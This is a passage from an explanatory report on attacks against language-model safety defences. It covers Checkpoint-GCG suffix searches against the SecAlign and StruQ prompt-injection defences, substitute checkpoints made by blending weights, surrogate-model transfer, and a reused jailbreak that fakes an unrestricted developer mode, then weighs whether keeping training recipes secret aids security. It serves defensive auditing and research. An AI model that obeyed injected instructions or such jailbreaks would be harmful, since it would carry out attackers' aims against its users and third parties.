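If they are right, StruQ's apparent strength on Mistral came much more from this mistake than from the attacker's lack of checkpoints. SecAlign still looks strong against ordinary GCG after the correction, so the checkpoint results matter most for SecAlign. The new figures are also inconsistent. For StruQ on Llama, Yang and colleagues report 42 per cent in this comparison but 26 per cent in their main results, a gap of eight prompts out of 50, so both numbers are best treated as approximate.

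### What it costs

Each GCG step takes about three seconds on an A100 data-centre chip. In a smaller test with 20 prompts, the attack went through 64 checkpoints and took an average of 2,033 steps. That is about 1.7 hours per prompt, and would cost around $3.40 at $2 per chip-hour. The main runs on Llama used 102 checkpoints. In the first version of the study, runs of that size averaged 5,056 steps, or 4.2 hours, but almost half of the successful attacks needed fewer than 1,000 steps in total.

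A developer could therefore audit 50 prompts for a few hundred dollars. It would also have to store the checkpoints, but a hundred full copies of an eight-billion-weight model take up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard drive.

### One suffix for many prompts

A suffix that works on one prompt is of limited use to an attacker, who usually doesn't know exactly what the user will ask. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for universal suffixes. At each checkpoint, they searched for a suffix that worked on one training prompt, then adjusted it to work on two, and so on up to ten, before moving to the next checkpoint. They tested the result on the 198 AlpacaFarm prompts not used in the search and on 500 prompts from another collection, SEP.

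| Defended model | GCG, equal steps: AlpacaFarm | Checkpoint-GCG: AlpacaFarm | Checkpoint-GCG: SEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlign, Llama 3 8B | 0% | 75.3% | 40.0% |
| SecAlign, Mistral 7B | 3.0% | 89.9% | 88.6% |
| SecAlign, Qwen2 1.5B | 3.5% | 78.3% | 78.8% |
| StruQ, Llama 3 8B | 74.2% | 88.9% | 96.2% |
| StruQ, Mistral 7B | 91.4% | 99.0% | 95.8% |
| StruQ, Qwen2 1.5B | 27.8% | 87.9% | 91.6% |

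Checkpoints helped greatly against SecAlign. They added much less against StruQ on the two larger models, because ordinary GCG could find a good universal suffix there if it ran long enough. The suffixes are universal only across user requests. The injected instruction was always the same, so an attacker who wanted the model to do something else might have to search again.

Longer suffixes did worse on unseen AlpacaFarm prompts. On Llama with SecAlign, lengthening the suffix to 25 tokens lowered the success rate from 75.3 to 64.1 per cent, and 30 tokens lowered it to 45.5 per cent, though every suffix worked on all ten training prompts. Yang and colleagues suspect that the extra tokens let the search overfit to details of those ten prompts. When Pandya and colleagues attacked prompts one at a time, however, more tokens generally helped, as one would expect when a suffix only has to work on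 one prompt.

Even the lowest success rate in the Checkpoint-GCG columns, 40 per cent, would be a serious risk if an attacker could try repeatedly. If the tries are independent, as Yang and colleagues assume, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent.

But the five tries may not be independent. If an attacker sends five emails to someone who always asks an assistant for the same kind of summary, the suffix may work on all five or on none. In the extreme case, it always works on 40 per cent of users and never on the rest, so five tries against one user are no better than one. The true figure will normally lie between 40 and 92 per cent, and will be closer to 92 if the attacker spreads the emails among different people and doesn't mind which of them falls victim.

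### Why following the training works

Yang and colleagues offer a short mathematical argument. Suppose one step of training changes the weights from θ to θ′ by moving them a small distance η in the direction that reduces the training loss ℓ. To a first approximation, the attacker's objective then changes as follows:

f(s; θ′) ≈ f(s; θ) − η ∇f · ∇ℓ,

where ∇f and ∇ℓ are the gradients of f and ℓ with respect to the weights. The defence training penalises answers that obey an injection, so reducing ℓ should usually reduce f as well. The two gradients then point in broadly similar directions, their product is positive, and the attack gets slightly weaker. Since η is small, though, one step can't weaken it much. A suffix that worked before the step will probably still work afterwards, or nearly work, and GCG has only a little ground to recover.

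The second half of the argument is that the best suffix changes gradually as the weights change, so a search that starts from the previous best suffix always starts close to the next. This can't be literally true, because a suffix is made of whole tokens and can only change in jumps. The printed run has both long stretches with no change and single checkpoints where the search took hundreds of steps. Yang and colleagues call the argument a heuristic, and their experiments are better evidence than the derivation.

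They also measured what the suffixes did inside the model. When a language model computes its next token, components called attention heads give each earlier token a weight, and each head's weights add up to 1. Earlier research had identified heads that shift weight from the user's request to the injected text when an injection succeeds. Yang and colleagues gave the final model the suffix from each checkpoint and averaged the weights over those heads.

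Suffixes from the first few checkpoints barely changed the final model's attention. Those from roughly the tenth to the fiftieth training step rapidly shifted it from the user's request to the injection, and later ones shifted it little further. The search spent most of its steps on those middle checkpoints. So the suffixes were getting better at diverting the final model long before the search reached it. Ordinary GCG measures only how likely the target answer is, and by that measure there would have been almost no progress at the same stage.

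These averages include only successful attacks, and a shift in attention might accompany success without causing it. Pandya and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the shift matters. Their attack searches for tokens that move the model's attention to the injection, and it worked far better against SecAlign than GCG did.

### Jailbreaks and retraining

Checkpoints helped less with jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues took Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and trained it further on 2,000 examples of refusals. With a suffix of only five tokens, ordinary GCG succeeded on 56 per cent of harmful requests and Checkpoint-GCG on 68 per cent. A grading model also scored how fully each reply answered the request, from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.34 for ordinary GCG and 0.50 for Checkpoint-GCG. Yang and colleagues don't state how many requests they used,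 so it's hard to say how much of the improvement could be chance.

Ordinary GCG already succeeded more than half the time here, which left less room for improvement. The checkpoints also covered only the added round of training. Meta's own safety training was already complete in the first checkpoint, so the search could not start from a model that would answer any request.

The success rates depend on a crude measure, too. A jailbreak counts as successful if the reply contains none of a fixed list of phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) prints the list, which includes "I'm sorry", "illegal" and even "Hello!". This measure counts a page of nonsense as a success, and it counts detailed instructions as a failure if they mention that the activity is illegal. The grading model's scores are probably more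 informative.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a developer could repair the defence by training on the suffixes that Checkpoint-GCG had found. They added the suffixes to 30 of their 50 test prompts and trained the SecAlign model further to prefer the legitimate answers. They then ran Checkpoint-GCG against the new model on the other 20 prompts, following the 35 checkpoints of the extra training.

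| Extra training | Checkpoint-GCG success on 20 other prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Injected instruction with no suffix | 95% |
| Injected instruction with suffixes from ordinary GCG | 85% |
| Injected instruction with suffixes from Checkpoint-GCG | 50% |

The third row matters because the model might only have learned to ignore anything that looks like gibberish, in which case suffixes from ordinary GCG should have helped about as much. But the gap between the last two rows is only seven prompts. All the training and testing also used the same instruction to print "Hacked", so the model may have learned to resist that instruction in particular. Even under these conditions, the attack still broke half of the prompts.

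### From informed attackers to auditors

When Yang and colleagues first published the attack in May 2025, they argued that real attackers may know something about how a developer trained a model, so tests should include an informed attacker. This is Kerckhoffs's assumption applied to the training recipe, with the attacker also holding the checkpoints. Even then, they acknowledged that such an attacker might be "unrealistically strong". In the current version, they instead treat checkpoints as unavailable to real attackers and present the method as a tool for developers to audit their own defences before release.

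The main finding hardly changed between the two versions. In the first version, from May 2025, the attack succeeded against SecAlign on nine of ten prompts with Llama and on all ten with Mistral, close to the 88 and 96 per cent reported later. The jailbreak result changed much more. The first version reported an increase from 20 to 60 per cent with a three-token suffix, so that effect seems to depend heavily on the settings.

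The newer argument is easier to defend. The older one assumed that attackers have the checkpoints, which is doubtful for closed models, since no checkpoints from the alignment training of Claude or GPT are known to have leaked. The newer one is closer to Diffie and Hellman's point that strong attacks make testing easier. A developer can't know what next year's best attack will be, but if the checkpoints provide a shortcut to the same weaknesses, it can find them now. The developer already has the checkpoints as a by-product of training.

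With this change, the 88 per cent figure no longer estimates how often real attackers would succeed. If nobody outside the company has the checkpoints, no outsider can run the attack, so the result has to matter for another reason.

### What a working suffix proves

The reason is that a suffix is only text. Yang and colleagues needed about a hundred checkpoints to find one, but anyone could then paste it into an email without having any checkpoints. The final model would respond in the same way whether the sender had found the suffix with checkpoints, by luck or on a web forum. Each suffix that works on the final model therefore proves that the model has a weakness, and the low score from ordinary GCG meant only that GCG had failed to find it.

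In the terms of Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, Checkpoint-GCG raises the lower bound on the worst case. On SecAlign with Llama, the share of prompts known to be breakable rose from 12 to 88 per cent. The other six prompts may be safe, or the search may have failed to find an attack that works on them. Withstanding Checkpoint-GCG would be better evidence of a model's robustness than withstanding GCG, but it would not be proof.

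SecAlign's designers could reply that the existence of a working suffix proves very little. Among 10¹⁰⁰ suffixes, some will almost certainly make any model print "Hacked". The right AES key also exists, and the cipher is secure because nobody can find it. By that standard, a defence only needs to make working suffixes too hard to find, and an attack that uses information outsiders lack doesn't show that the defence has failed.

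This is a fair objection, but the two cases rest on very different evidence. Cryptographers can calculate how much computation a search through all AES keys would take, and they have spent decades looking for shortcuts. The main evidence that SecAlign's weaknesses were hard to find was that GCG and a few similar programs had failed to find them. Checkpoint-GCG showed that they failed because of where they started searching. It used the same search procedure and about the same number of steps, and it ended at suffixes that ordinary GCG could in principle have reached.

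Yang and colleagues trained their own copies of the defences, with slightly different hardware and settings, so their suffixes strictly show weaknesses only in those copies. Pandya and colleagues attacked models supplied by the designers. They had the weights but no checkpoints, and could add up to 25 tokens before the injected instruction, after it or both. They succeeded 57 per cent of the time against SecAlign on Llama 3 and 75 per cent on Mistral. Their paper appeared in July 2025, two months after the first version of Checkpoint-GCG and nine months after SecAlign.

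## Can attackers without the checkpoints exploit the same weaknesses?

Attackers without the checkpoints can often exploit the same weaknesses if they have the weights of a suitable model. An outsider can make a good substitute for SecAlign's checkpoints by averaging two sets of weights, and a suffix developed on one model sometimes works on a closely related one. There is much less evidence about attackers who know how a developer trained or protected a model but have no weights.

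### Making substitute checkpoints

Suppose an attacker has the model that SecAlign's training started from and the defended model that came out of it, but nothing in between. If θ₀ is the first set of weights and θ₁ the second, the attacker can blend them:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

The blend is the undefended model at α = 0 and the defended one at α = 1. Yang and colleagues made 51 of these models for Llama 3 8B and attacked them in order, starting each attack from the suffix found for the previous model, as Checkpoint-GCG does with real checkpoints. The attack succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts, or 90 per cent. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be from 69.9 to 97.2 per cent.

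The blends worked about as well as real checkpoints. The search took an average of 1,205 steps per prompt, or about an hour on one chip, and would cost roughly $2. With 41 real checkpoints, the same researchers also broke 90 per cent of 20 prompts, but needed 1,764 steps. With 64 real checkpoints they broke all 20, but the search took longer still.

This makes sense, because their argument for why checkpoints help depends only on neighbouring models being similar, whether or not training passed through them. SecAlign also uses a training method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a compact adjustment to add to them. Blending the two models is therefore the same as gradually increasing that adjustment from zero to full strength.

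Blending may work less well on a chat model such as Apertus, which goes through several rounds of training after pretraining, whereas SecAlign is a single, fairly short round. A model halfway between the weights from before and after all those rounds might not write sensible text. Yang and colleagues report the experiment for only one model and one defence. The attacker also needs both sets of weights, which rules out closed models. If the result holds for other defences, a developer that has released the weights from before and after a round of training gains very little by withholding the checkpoints in between.

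### Attacking through a related model

An attacker who can't get the target's weights can develop an attack on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope it works on the target too. Yang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B with SecAlign as the surrogate and Meta-SecAlign-8B as the target. Meta made the target by applying an improved version of SecAlign to the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B.

The universal suffix that Checkpoint-GCG found on the surrogate worked on the target 63.9 per cent of the time with no changes. An attacker who also had the target's final weights could improve it with only five more search steps on ten training prompts. The improved suffix worked on 78.3 per cent of 198 new prompts, about as often as the original had worked on the surrogate. A suffix that ordinary GCG found on the same surrogate never worked on the target, even after 5,000 more search steps there.

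Suffixes from Mistral and Qwen surrogates also never worked. Those surrogates had presumably been through SecAlign's training too. If so, a shared recipe wasn't enough, and the attack needed a surrogate from the target's model family. One reason could be that each family splits text into tokens differently, so a string tuned as 20 specific tokens becomes a different sequence of tokens in another family. It is unclear how much the shared recipe contributed to the success within the Llama family. Finding out would require testing a surrogate from the same family with an unrelated defence.

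The recipe did help Yang and colleagues make their checkpoints, which they built from SecAlign's public code and data, and any outsider could do the same. When a defence's recipe and starting model are both public, an attacker can get a close copy of the training history without a leak.

The small, separately pretrained models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* also suggest that ancestry matters more than the recipe.

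### Knowing only the base model

Many companies take a public model and train it further for purposes such as answering customers' questions. They may keep that training secret, but the weights they started from are public. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much those starting weights help a jailbreaker. The attacker in the study knows which public model the target came from and has its weights, but knows nothing about the later training and can't send the target any trial prompts.

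Researchers used GCG to write jailbreaks on several public models, then tried them on five further-trained versions of each. The jailbreaks consistently worked better on versions of the model they were written on than on versions of other models. The comparison changes only which public model the attacker started with, so it isolates the value of knowing which one the target was trained from.

Tan and colleagues also looked inside the public models for what makes jailbreaks transfer. They recorded a public model's internal activations as it processed jailbreaks that worked on it. A simple linear classifier could predict from these activations which jailbreaks would also work on the model's descendants. Whatever made a jailbreak transfer was therefore present before the companies began their own training. The researchers used the classifier to steer the search towards jailbreaks that transfer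 and to build a defence.

The later training in these tests taught the models new tasks and didn't try to make them safer. A company that added its own alignment training might remove more of the inherited weaknesses. The SecAlign experiment is some evidence against this, since the suffix transferred from the surrogate to a target whose extra training was meant to stop exactly this kind of attack. However, the surrogate had been through similar training.

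### Making a relative by imitation

Jailbreaks can also transfer between models with no common ancestor. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model.

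To measure how alike two models are, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, and recorded these as links. If G is the set of links for one model and G′ the set for the other, the similarity is

|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

the share of all the links that the two models have in common. It is 1 if the models agree completely about which prompts resemble each other, and 0 if they never agree. Using only harmless prompts kept the models' refusal training from affecting the result directly.

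The more alike two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted whether it would work on the other. Transfer was never low between very similar models, though it was also high between some dissimilar ones. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights.

A later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), describes three experiments in which Angell and colleagues deliberately made pairs of models more alike. In one, they trained Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate the answers that Google's Gemma 2 27B gave to 52,000 harmless requests, and included 5,120 of Qwen's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. The similarity between the two models rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks developed on the imitator worked better on Gemma than jailbreaks developed on the original Qwen, and the other two pairs showed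 the same result.

The attacker in this experiment doesn't need the target's weights or recipe, and can build the surrogate without sending the target any harmful requests. The attack is therefore relevant to closed models, although all the targets were open. A company might detect the attack if one customer sent all 52,000 questions. Imitation also barely changed the similarity between two models that already belonged to the same family.

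### Old jailbreaks on new models

Developers often release a new model as the successor to an old one, and attackers can try attacks that worked on the old one. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (May 2026) report a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the safety organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request that they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It pretends to put the model into an unrestricted test mode for developers. The unchanged jailbreak worked every time through DeepSeek's official service, on requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They estimate that the attack takes a person about 15 minutes.

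The test doesn't establish that V4-Pro inherited a specific weakness from V3.2. Struppek and colleagues also wrote two jailbreaks of their own, one that claimed special authority for the user and one that began the model's reply with a fake assessment that the request was safe. Both succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time. A model vulnerable to nearly every jailbreak will also be vulnerable to its predecessor's, whether or not the two have much training in common. DeepSeek hasn't published its alignment data, so outsiders can't check how much they share. The report also doesn't give the number of prompts. It does show that an attacker could break V4-Pro without knowing anything about its recipe.

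Attacks have also carried over from small open models to much larger closed ones. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* introduces a September 2026 interview in which Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, discusses jailbreaks that moved "straight to frontier systems". He was probably describing the 2023 paper he co-wrote that introduced GCG, so the interview shouldn't count as new evidence about 2026 models. Zingg and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that attacks developed with one model's weights can work on other models, sometimes even unrelated ones.

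That kind of transfer may have become harder. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, based on an interview with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, reports that gibberish suffixes still work but transfer less well as companies' private training methods diverge. This explanation fits what Angell and colleagues found about similar models, but the piece gives no figures to support it. According to Gleave, many of the most effective techniques now resemble tricking a gullible person. Attackers need neither the weights nor the recipe to claim to be licensed experts, set up a role-play or tell the model that refusing is deeply offensive in their culture, though they usually have to combine several of these tactics.

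Some models are harder to jailbreak than DeepSeek's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's July 2026 estimates of the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack the testers ran, and they found no universal jailbreak for either model below an estimated $14,000. An attacker who can only reuse known tricks may fail against models like these, and inside knowledge could be more useful.

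### Knowing the data or the guardrails

An attacker might learn from published training data where a model's safety training is thin. Zingg and colleagues review several studies in which jailbreaks worked better in languages that are rare in the training data. This is probably because the model is good enough at these languages to answer a request but not to detect that the request is harmful. They also cite evidence that the mechanism behind refusals is largely the same in every language, but that models are worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in languages other than English.

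Zingg and colleagues suggest that an attacker with the data could look up which languages are scarce in pretraining or in the alignment examples, and use those. This is plausible, but the studies they review show only that rare languages help, not that reading the data does. An attacker can guess that Zulu is rarer than Spanish on the web, and trying a request in twenty languages takes only twenty queries. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, one of the studies they cite, is about a closed model whose training data is secret.

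The alignment data could reveal more to an attacker than the pretraining data. A language might be common on the web but missing from the safety examples, and an outsider would find that harder to guess. But the developer can find the same gap, and Zingg and colleagues report that alignment training in more languages reduces the problem.

They are more cautious about guardrails, the filters and other protections around a model, and cite three studies as "some evidence" that access to guardrails helps attackers. One of these, *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured such an advantage in its test of MELON. But MELON relied on a hidden sentence, and Ma and colleagues found no similar advantage against the PIGuard filter.

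Knowing the training pipeline may be more useful for poisoning, where an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. Zingg and colleagues cite studies suggesting that an attacker who knows how a developer filters its data can write material that gets past the filter. This knowledge helps only if the attacker gets it early enough to act before or during training.

Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing, so people who want to misuse an open-weight model on their own computers have little need to know its alignment recipe.

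### Which advantages researchers have measured

Nearly all the measured advantages come from access to model weights. Tan and colleagues compared the right base model with the wrong ones, and Yang and colleagues compared suffixes from a surrogate's training history with suffixes from its final version alone. The interpolation result has no control on the same 20 prompts, but ordinary GCG did so badly against SecAlign in the main tests that interpolation's advantage is hard to doubt.

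How much a training recipe alone would help an attacker is mostly conjecture. In the SecAlign experiments, the recipe was useful because the attacker could run it on a public model from the right family. Someone who knew the recipe for a closed model would have no such model to start from, and a copy built on a different base model might be a poor guide to the original. Whether attackers would gain from reading the training data is also untested, and Zingg and colleagues themselves call for research to measure the added risk from open weights, data and pipelines, separately and in combination.

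A direct test would give two red teams the same model, number of queries and computing power, but give only one the recipe. The MELON comparison comes closest, but it concerned the design of a defence added around a model, not how a developer trained the model. Without such a test, nobody knows how much more a former employee who remembers the recipe, but took no weights, could do than any other attacker.

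## Does keeping the training recipe secret make a model safer?

Keeping a training recipe secret probably makes a model slightly harder to attack if the model runs only on its developer's servers, but probably makes little difference once anyone can download the weights. Both judgements are tentative because nobody has compared attackers who know a recipe with attackers who don't. The arguments on each side come mostly from older debates about software and rest on assumptions that language models only partly meet.

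### What secrecy can gain

*Security Through Obscurity*, an essay from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, is by someone who helped popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity", and it says that people misuse the phrase. A defender wants attacks to take more work or, failing that, to be noticed. Secrecy helps with both, because an attacker who doesn't know the design has to probe the system, and the probing may expose the attacker. Someone who doesn't know what a chatbot's safety training covered may have to send hundreds of prompts to find a gap, and the company can look for accounts that do this.

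Secrecy can also delay attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full public disclosure of a software flaw made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, but did not change the total number of attacks. A training recipe is less directly useful to an attacker than a specific flaw, so publishing a recipe would presumably have a weaker effect. The delay helps only if the defender uses it to fix weaknesses.

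The case for secrecy is better for flaws that can't be fixed in time. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (Anderson, 2005) describes security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that if a program has a great many unrelated flaws, fixing one barely makes the program harder to attack. Announcing the flaw, though, makes every copy that still has it trivial to attack. On those assumptions, finding and publishing flaws could do more harm than good.

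Developers sometimes cite security as their reason for withholding material, as the Apertus team did with the criteria for its manual safety tests. Other motives are unrelated to attacks. Zingg and colleagues point out that owners of valuable private data are unlikely to let a developer publish it, so some otherwise open developers release most but not all of their data. Park and Park add that technology companies want to protect their intellectual property, and that the security argument also serves this interest. Outsiders usually can't tell which motive matters most to a particular company.

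### What it costs

The same CERIAS essay calls this kind of protection brittle because little of it remains once an attacker discovers the secret. An attacker who keeps quiet about the discovery can exploit it for a long time. The essay concludes that owners can use secrecy but shouldn't make it their main defence.

Anderson gives an example of how suddenly such a defence can fail. Banks protect cash-machine PINs with special processors, which had been in use for about twenty years when he wrote. Some of the manuals were online, but hardly anyone outside the payment industry had looked at them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. As with the MIFARE chip, obscurity had also kept away people who might have helped fix the flaws.

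Secrecy can also leave customers with false confidence. When Anderson and his colleagues published attacks on another product, its vendors told customers that the attacks were "not important", and the customers did nothing. In another case, the researchers gave a vendor time to fix a flaw before they published it, but the vendor spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame. In Anderson's experience, security vendors often shipped a fix only when publicity forced them to.

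The most serious drawback of secrecy for AI companies may be the loss of honest testers, who, unlike criminals, worry about breaking terms of service. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that secrecy can make an attack harder, but warn that AI companies' terms of service discourage outsiders from testing their models.

Keeping only a key secret, as Kerckhoffs advised, isn't always possible. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from a Princeton research centre, gives the example of a navy that can't encrypt a troopship and so has to hide its route. A developer whose model has no key is in much the same position and has to ask whether hiding the recipe helps attackers or honest testers more.

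### When the two effects cancel

In 2002 Anderson proved that, under ideal conditions, it makes no difference to security whether a system is open or closed. His proof starts from a standard result about testing large programs. Testers find the easy flaws first, so later ones take longer to find. After t hours of testing, the chance of finding another flaw in the next hour is roughly K/t, where K depends on the code's initial quality. If K is 1, a program tested for 10,000 hours will run for about another 10,000 before someone finds the next flaw.

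Suppose that hiding the design makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Each hour of testing then achieves only 1/λ as much, so more flaws survive. After t hours of testing, someone who could see the design would find flaws at a rate of λK/t. Attackers who can't see it are λ times slower, so their rate is K/t, the same as for an open system. If λ is 5, then 10,000 hours of testing remove only as many flaws as 2,000 hours would on an open system. An attacker with the design would need about 2,000 hours to find the next flaw, while an attacker without it would need about 10,000, the same as for an open system tested for 10,000 hours.

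Some evidence suggests that the two effects roughly cancel in practice. Zingg and colleagues cite a study that found no significant difference in the number or severity of flaws between open-source and closed software.

The effects cancel only if testers and attackers have the same information. If a developer's staff test with access to the design and attackers work without it, the attackers' rate drops to K/(λt), and in the example they would need 50,000 hours. This is the best argument for combining a secret recipe with well-informed internal testing. Anderson thought the advantage would not last for commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside users, working without the source code, soon do far more testing than the staff ever did. The size of λ is unknown for training recipes. If it is close to 1, the choice between secrecy and openness will not matter much.

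Anderson's proof also assumes that a system has many independent flaws, that people find them at random, and that the owner fixes each one immediately. He thought the theorem was useful mainly because it shows where to look for real differences, which arise when one of these assumptions fails.

One of his examples, which bears on jailbreaks, is a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours on average to find. An attacker needs only one flaw and will find it in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find roughly a thousand flaws, so the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is about one in a thousand. Secrecy helps the owner of such a system, because losing the honest testers does little harm and hiding the design makes every attack take λ times as long. Jailbreaks are numerous, but they may not be independent. Retraining SecAlign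 on suffixes from Checkpoint-GCG cut the attack's success on other prompts by half, which suggests that some of the weaknesses had a common cause.

### Who chooses to look

Anderson's theorem doesn't cover whether honest and malicious people are equally willing to examine a closed system. In October 2026, Park and Park used game theory to argue that they are not.

In the model, each hacker examines one system or none. An honest hacker who finds a flaw reports it so that the owner can fix it, while a malicious one exploits or sells it. If several hackers examine the same system, each one's chance of finding a flaw first depends on their share of the group's total skill. Examining an open system is free, but examining a closed one has a cost, k. Honest and malicious hackers are equally skilled on average, but the malicious ones gain more from a flaw. Selling a serious flaw can bring what one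 honest hacker called "life-changing money", whereas reporting it might earn a modest bounty and some professional credit.

A simplified version with two hackers of equal skill, who each know whether the other is honest, shows why this matters. There is one open system and one closed system. A flaw in either is worth 2 to the honest hacker and 10 to the malicious one, and examining the closed system costs 4. If both choose the same system, each has an even chance of finding the flaw first. Their expected gains are:

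| | Malicious hacker picks open | Malicious hacker picks closed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest hacker picks open | Honest 1, malicious 5 | Honest 2, malicious 6 |
| Honest hacker picks closed | Honest −2, malicious 10 | Honest −3, malicious 1 |

The honest hacker always does better with the open system, because attacking the closed one costs 4 and the flaw is worth only 2 to them. The malicious hacker therefore picks the closed system, expecting 6 from having it alone rather than 5 from competing for the open one. Neither can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. The honest hacker finds the flaw in the open system and its owner fixes it, while the malicious hacker finds the one in the closed system.

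The cost of entry deterred the well-meaning hacker but not the malicious one. If it had been higher than 5, the malicious hacker would also have chosen the open system, nobody would have examined the closed one, and secrecy would have worked. Park and Park's two-hacker model, in which neither hacker knows the other's skill or motives, has a similar limit. If a flaw is worth at least 2k to a malicious hacker, the closed system is more likely to fall to one, so secrecy can be safer only if a flaw is worth less than that. Park and Park consider very high costs unrealistic, given how long people have been finding flaws in proprietary products.

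Park and Park then extend the model to many hackers and many systems of different value. If enough hackers take part, and very large rewards are more common among the malicious ones, a malicious hacker is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in any closed system than in any open one. They also calculate cautious upper limits on how many hackers are needed when a fifth of them are malicious. If the malicious hackers value a flaw twice as highly on average as the honest ones do, 6 to 28 hackers are enough, depending on the other settings. If the two groups value flaws almost equally, the limit ranges from 15 to 4,303.

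The proof needs at least some honest hackers to be able to examine open systems for free. If everyone has to pay even a little, the result can fail when the number of hackers becomes extremely large, although Park and Park expect it to hold for realistic numbers. Even if a developer has published all of a language model, someone has to pay for the chips needed to examine it thoroughly.

A bigger complication is that their definition of an open system covers promises not to sue researchers and payments for reported flaws, as well as published documentation. A company can therefore keep its recipe secret and still be fairly open in their sense. In the example above, suppose the owner of the closed system gives the honest hacker free access and adds a bounty of 3. The honest hacker now expects at least 2.5 from the closed system and at most 2 from the open one, so picks the closed one. The malicious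 hacker would expect only 1 from competing there, against 10 from the open system, so moves to the open one. This reverses the result without the company publishing anything.

Park and Park's model therefore supports making honest testing easier more strongly than it supports publishing recipes. Publishing a recipe often makes testing easier, since a tester who has it will probably work faster, but a company can instead give the recipe only to testers it trusts.

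### What happens after someone finds a flaw

Park and Park count a system as more secure if an honest hacker is more likely to find its flaw first. This makes sense if the owner then fixes the flaw, but their model leaves out that stage, which causes most of the trouble for language models.

Ordinary software is fairly easy to repair because a fix usually changes a few lines of code and reaches users through automatic updates. Zingg and colleagues explain that language models have no equivalent. A developer can train the model a little further or try to make it unlearn something, but these methods are unreliable and sometimes only hide the weakness better. The only sure way to remove a weakness is to retrain the model from scratch, which is too expensive to do for each new jailbreak. Even then, the new model might still produce something harmful.

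Released weights make this worse because nobody can recall them. If a developer publishes a repaired version, people can keep using the old one. The repair may not work on copies that users have modified, and people who run the model offline may never hear about it.

The victims of a jailbreak may also be people who have never used the model. Someone who installs a software update is usually protecting themselves, and each update leaves attackers with one fewer target. A jailbreaker who wants help with a biological weapon has no reason to install the safer version, and law-abiding users who install it don't protect the people in danger. This difference applies much more to jailbreaks than to prompt injection, because a company whose email assistant might forward its inbox to a stranger has a strong reason to install a better model.

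For these reasons, Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness currently helps attackers of language models more than defenders. They add that finding a weakness now depends mostly on how much computing power someone is willing to use, and that attackers may use more because they profit directly. This supports Park and Park's premise that malicious hackers have more to gain, but it weakens the conclusion, because an honest person finding a flaw first matters much less if nobody can repair it.

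Something similar may be happening with ordinary software. Park and Park note that AI tools now find flaws faster than programmers can fix them, so a backlog is growing. They think this would strengthen their result, because honest hackers have less reason to look for flaws that will go unfixed. They may be right about who finds a flaw first, but the backlog also makes an honest discovery less useful, and their measure of security doesn't include that effect.

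The game also leaves out a benefit of openness. According to Zingg and colleagues, researchers learned much of what they know about weaknesses in language models from open-weight models, and have applied it to closed ones. An honest tester who finds a flaw in one model may help other developers, or help the same developer improve its next model, even if the original stays unfixed.

### Secrets that the owner can change

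Peter Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain why computer scientists distrust secrecy while armies depend on it. He compared how much a disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. Advocates of open-source software assume that disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers very little. Disclosing military plans usually has the opposite effect. If a disclosure would help both sides, as when police and intelligence agencies hold information about the same threat, it may be sensible to share the information only with chosen defenders.

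Whether secrecy helps depends largely on how often attackers can try. The draft paper *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may well catch the first intruder, but anyone who survives will tell the others, who will then walk around it. Attackers of computer systems can usually try repeatedly and easily, and share what they learn, so hidden traps soon stop working. This describes chatbots well, because an attempt takes seconds and people post successful jailbreaks on social media.

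Defenders can make a known defense surprising again by changing it at unpredictable times. A company that serves its model online can do something like this with its safety classifiers, because it can replace a classifier for every user at once without announcing what it has changed. Alignment training stays the same until the developer releases another model. The company can also limit how many requests each account sends, but nobody can force these measures on people who run a model on their own computers.

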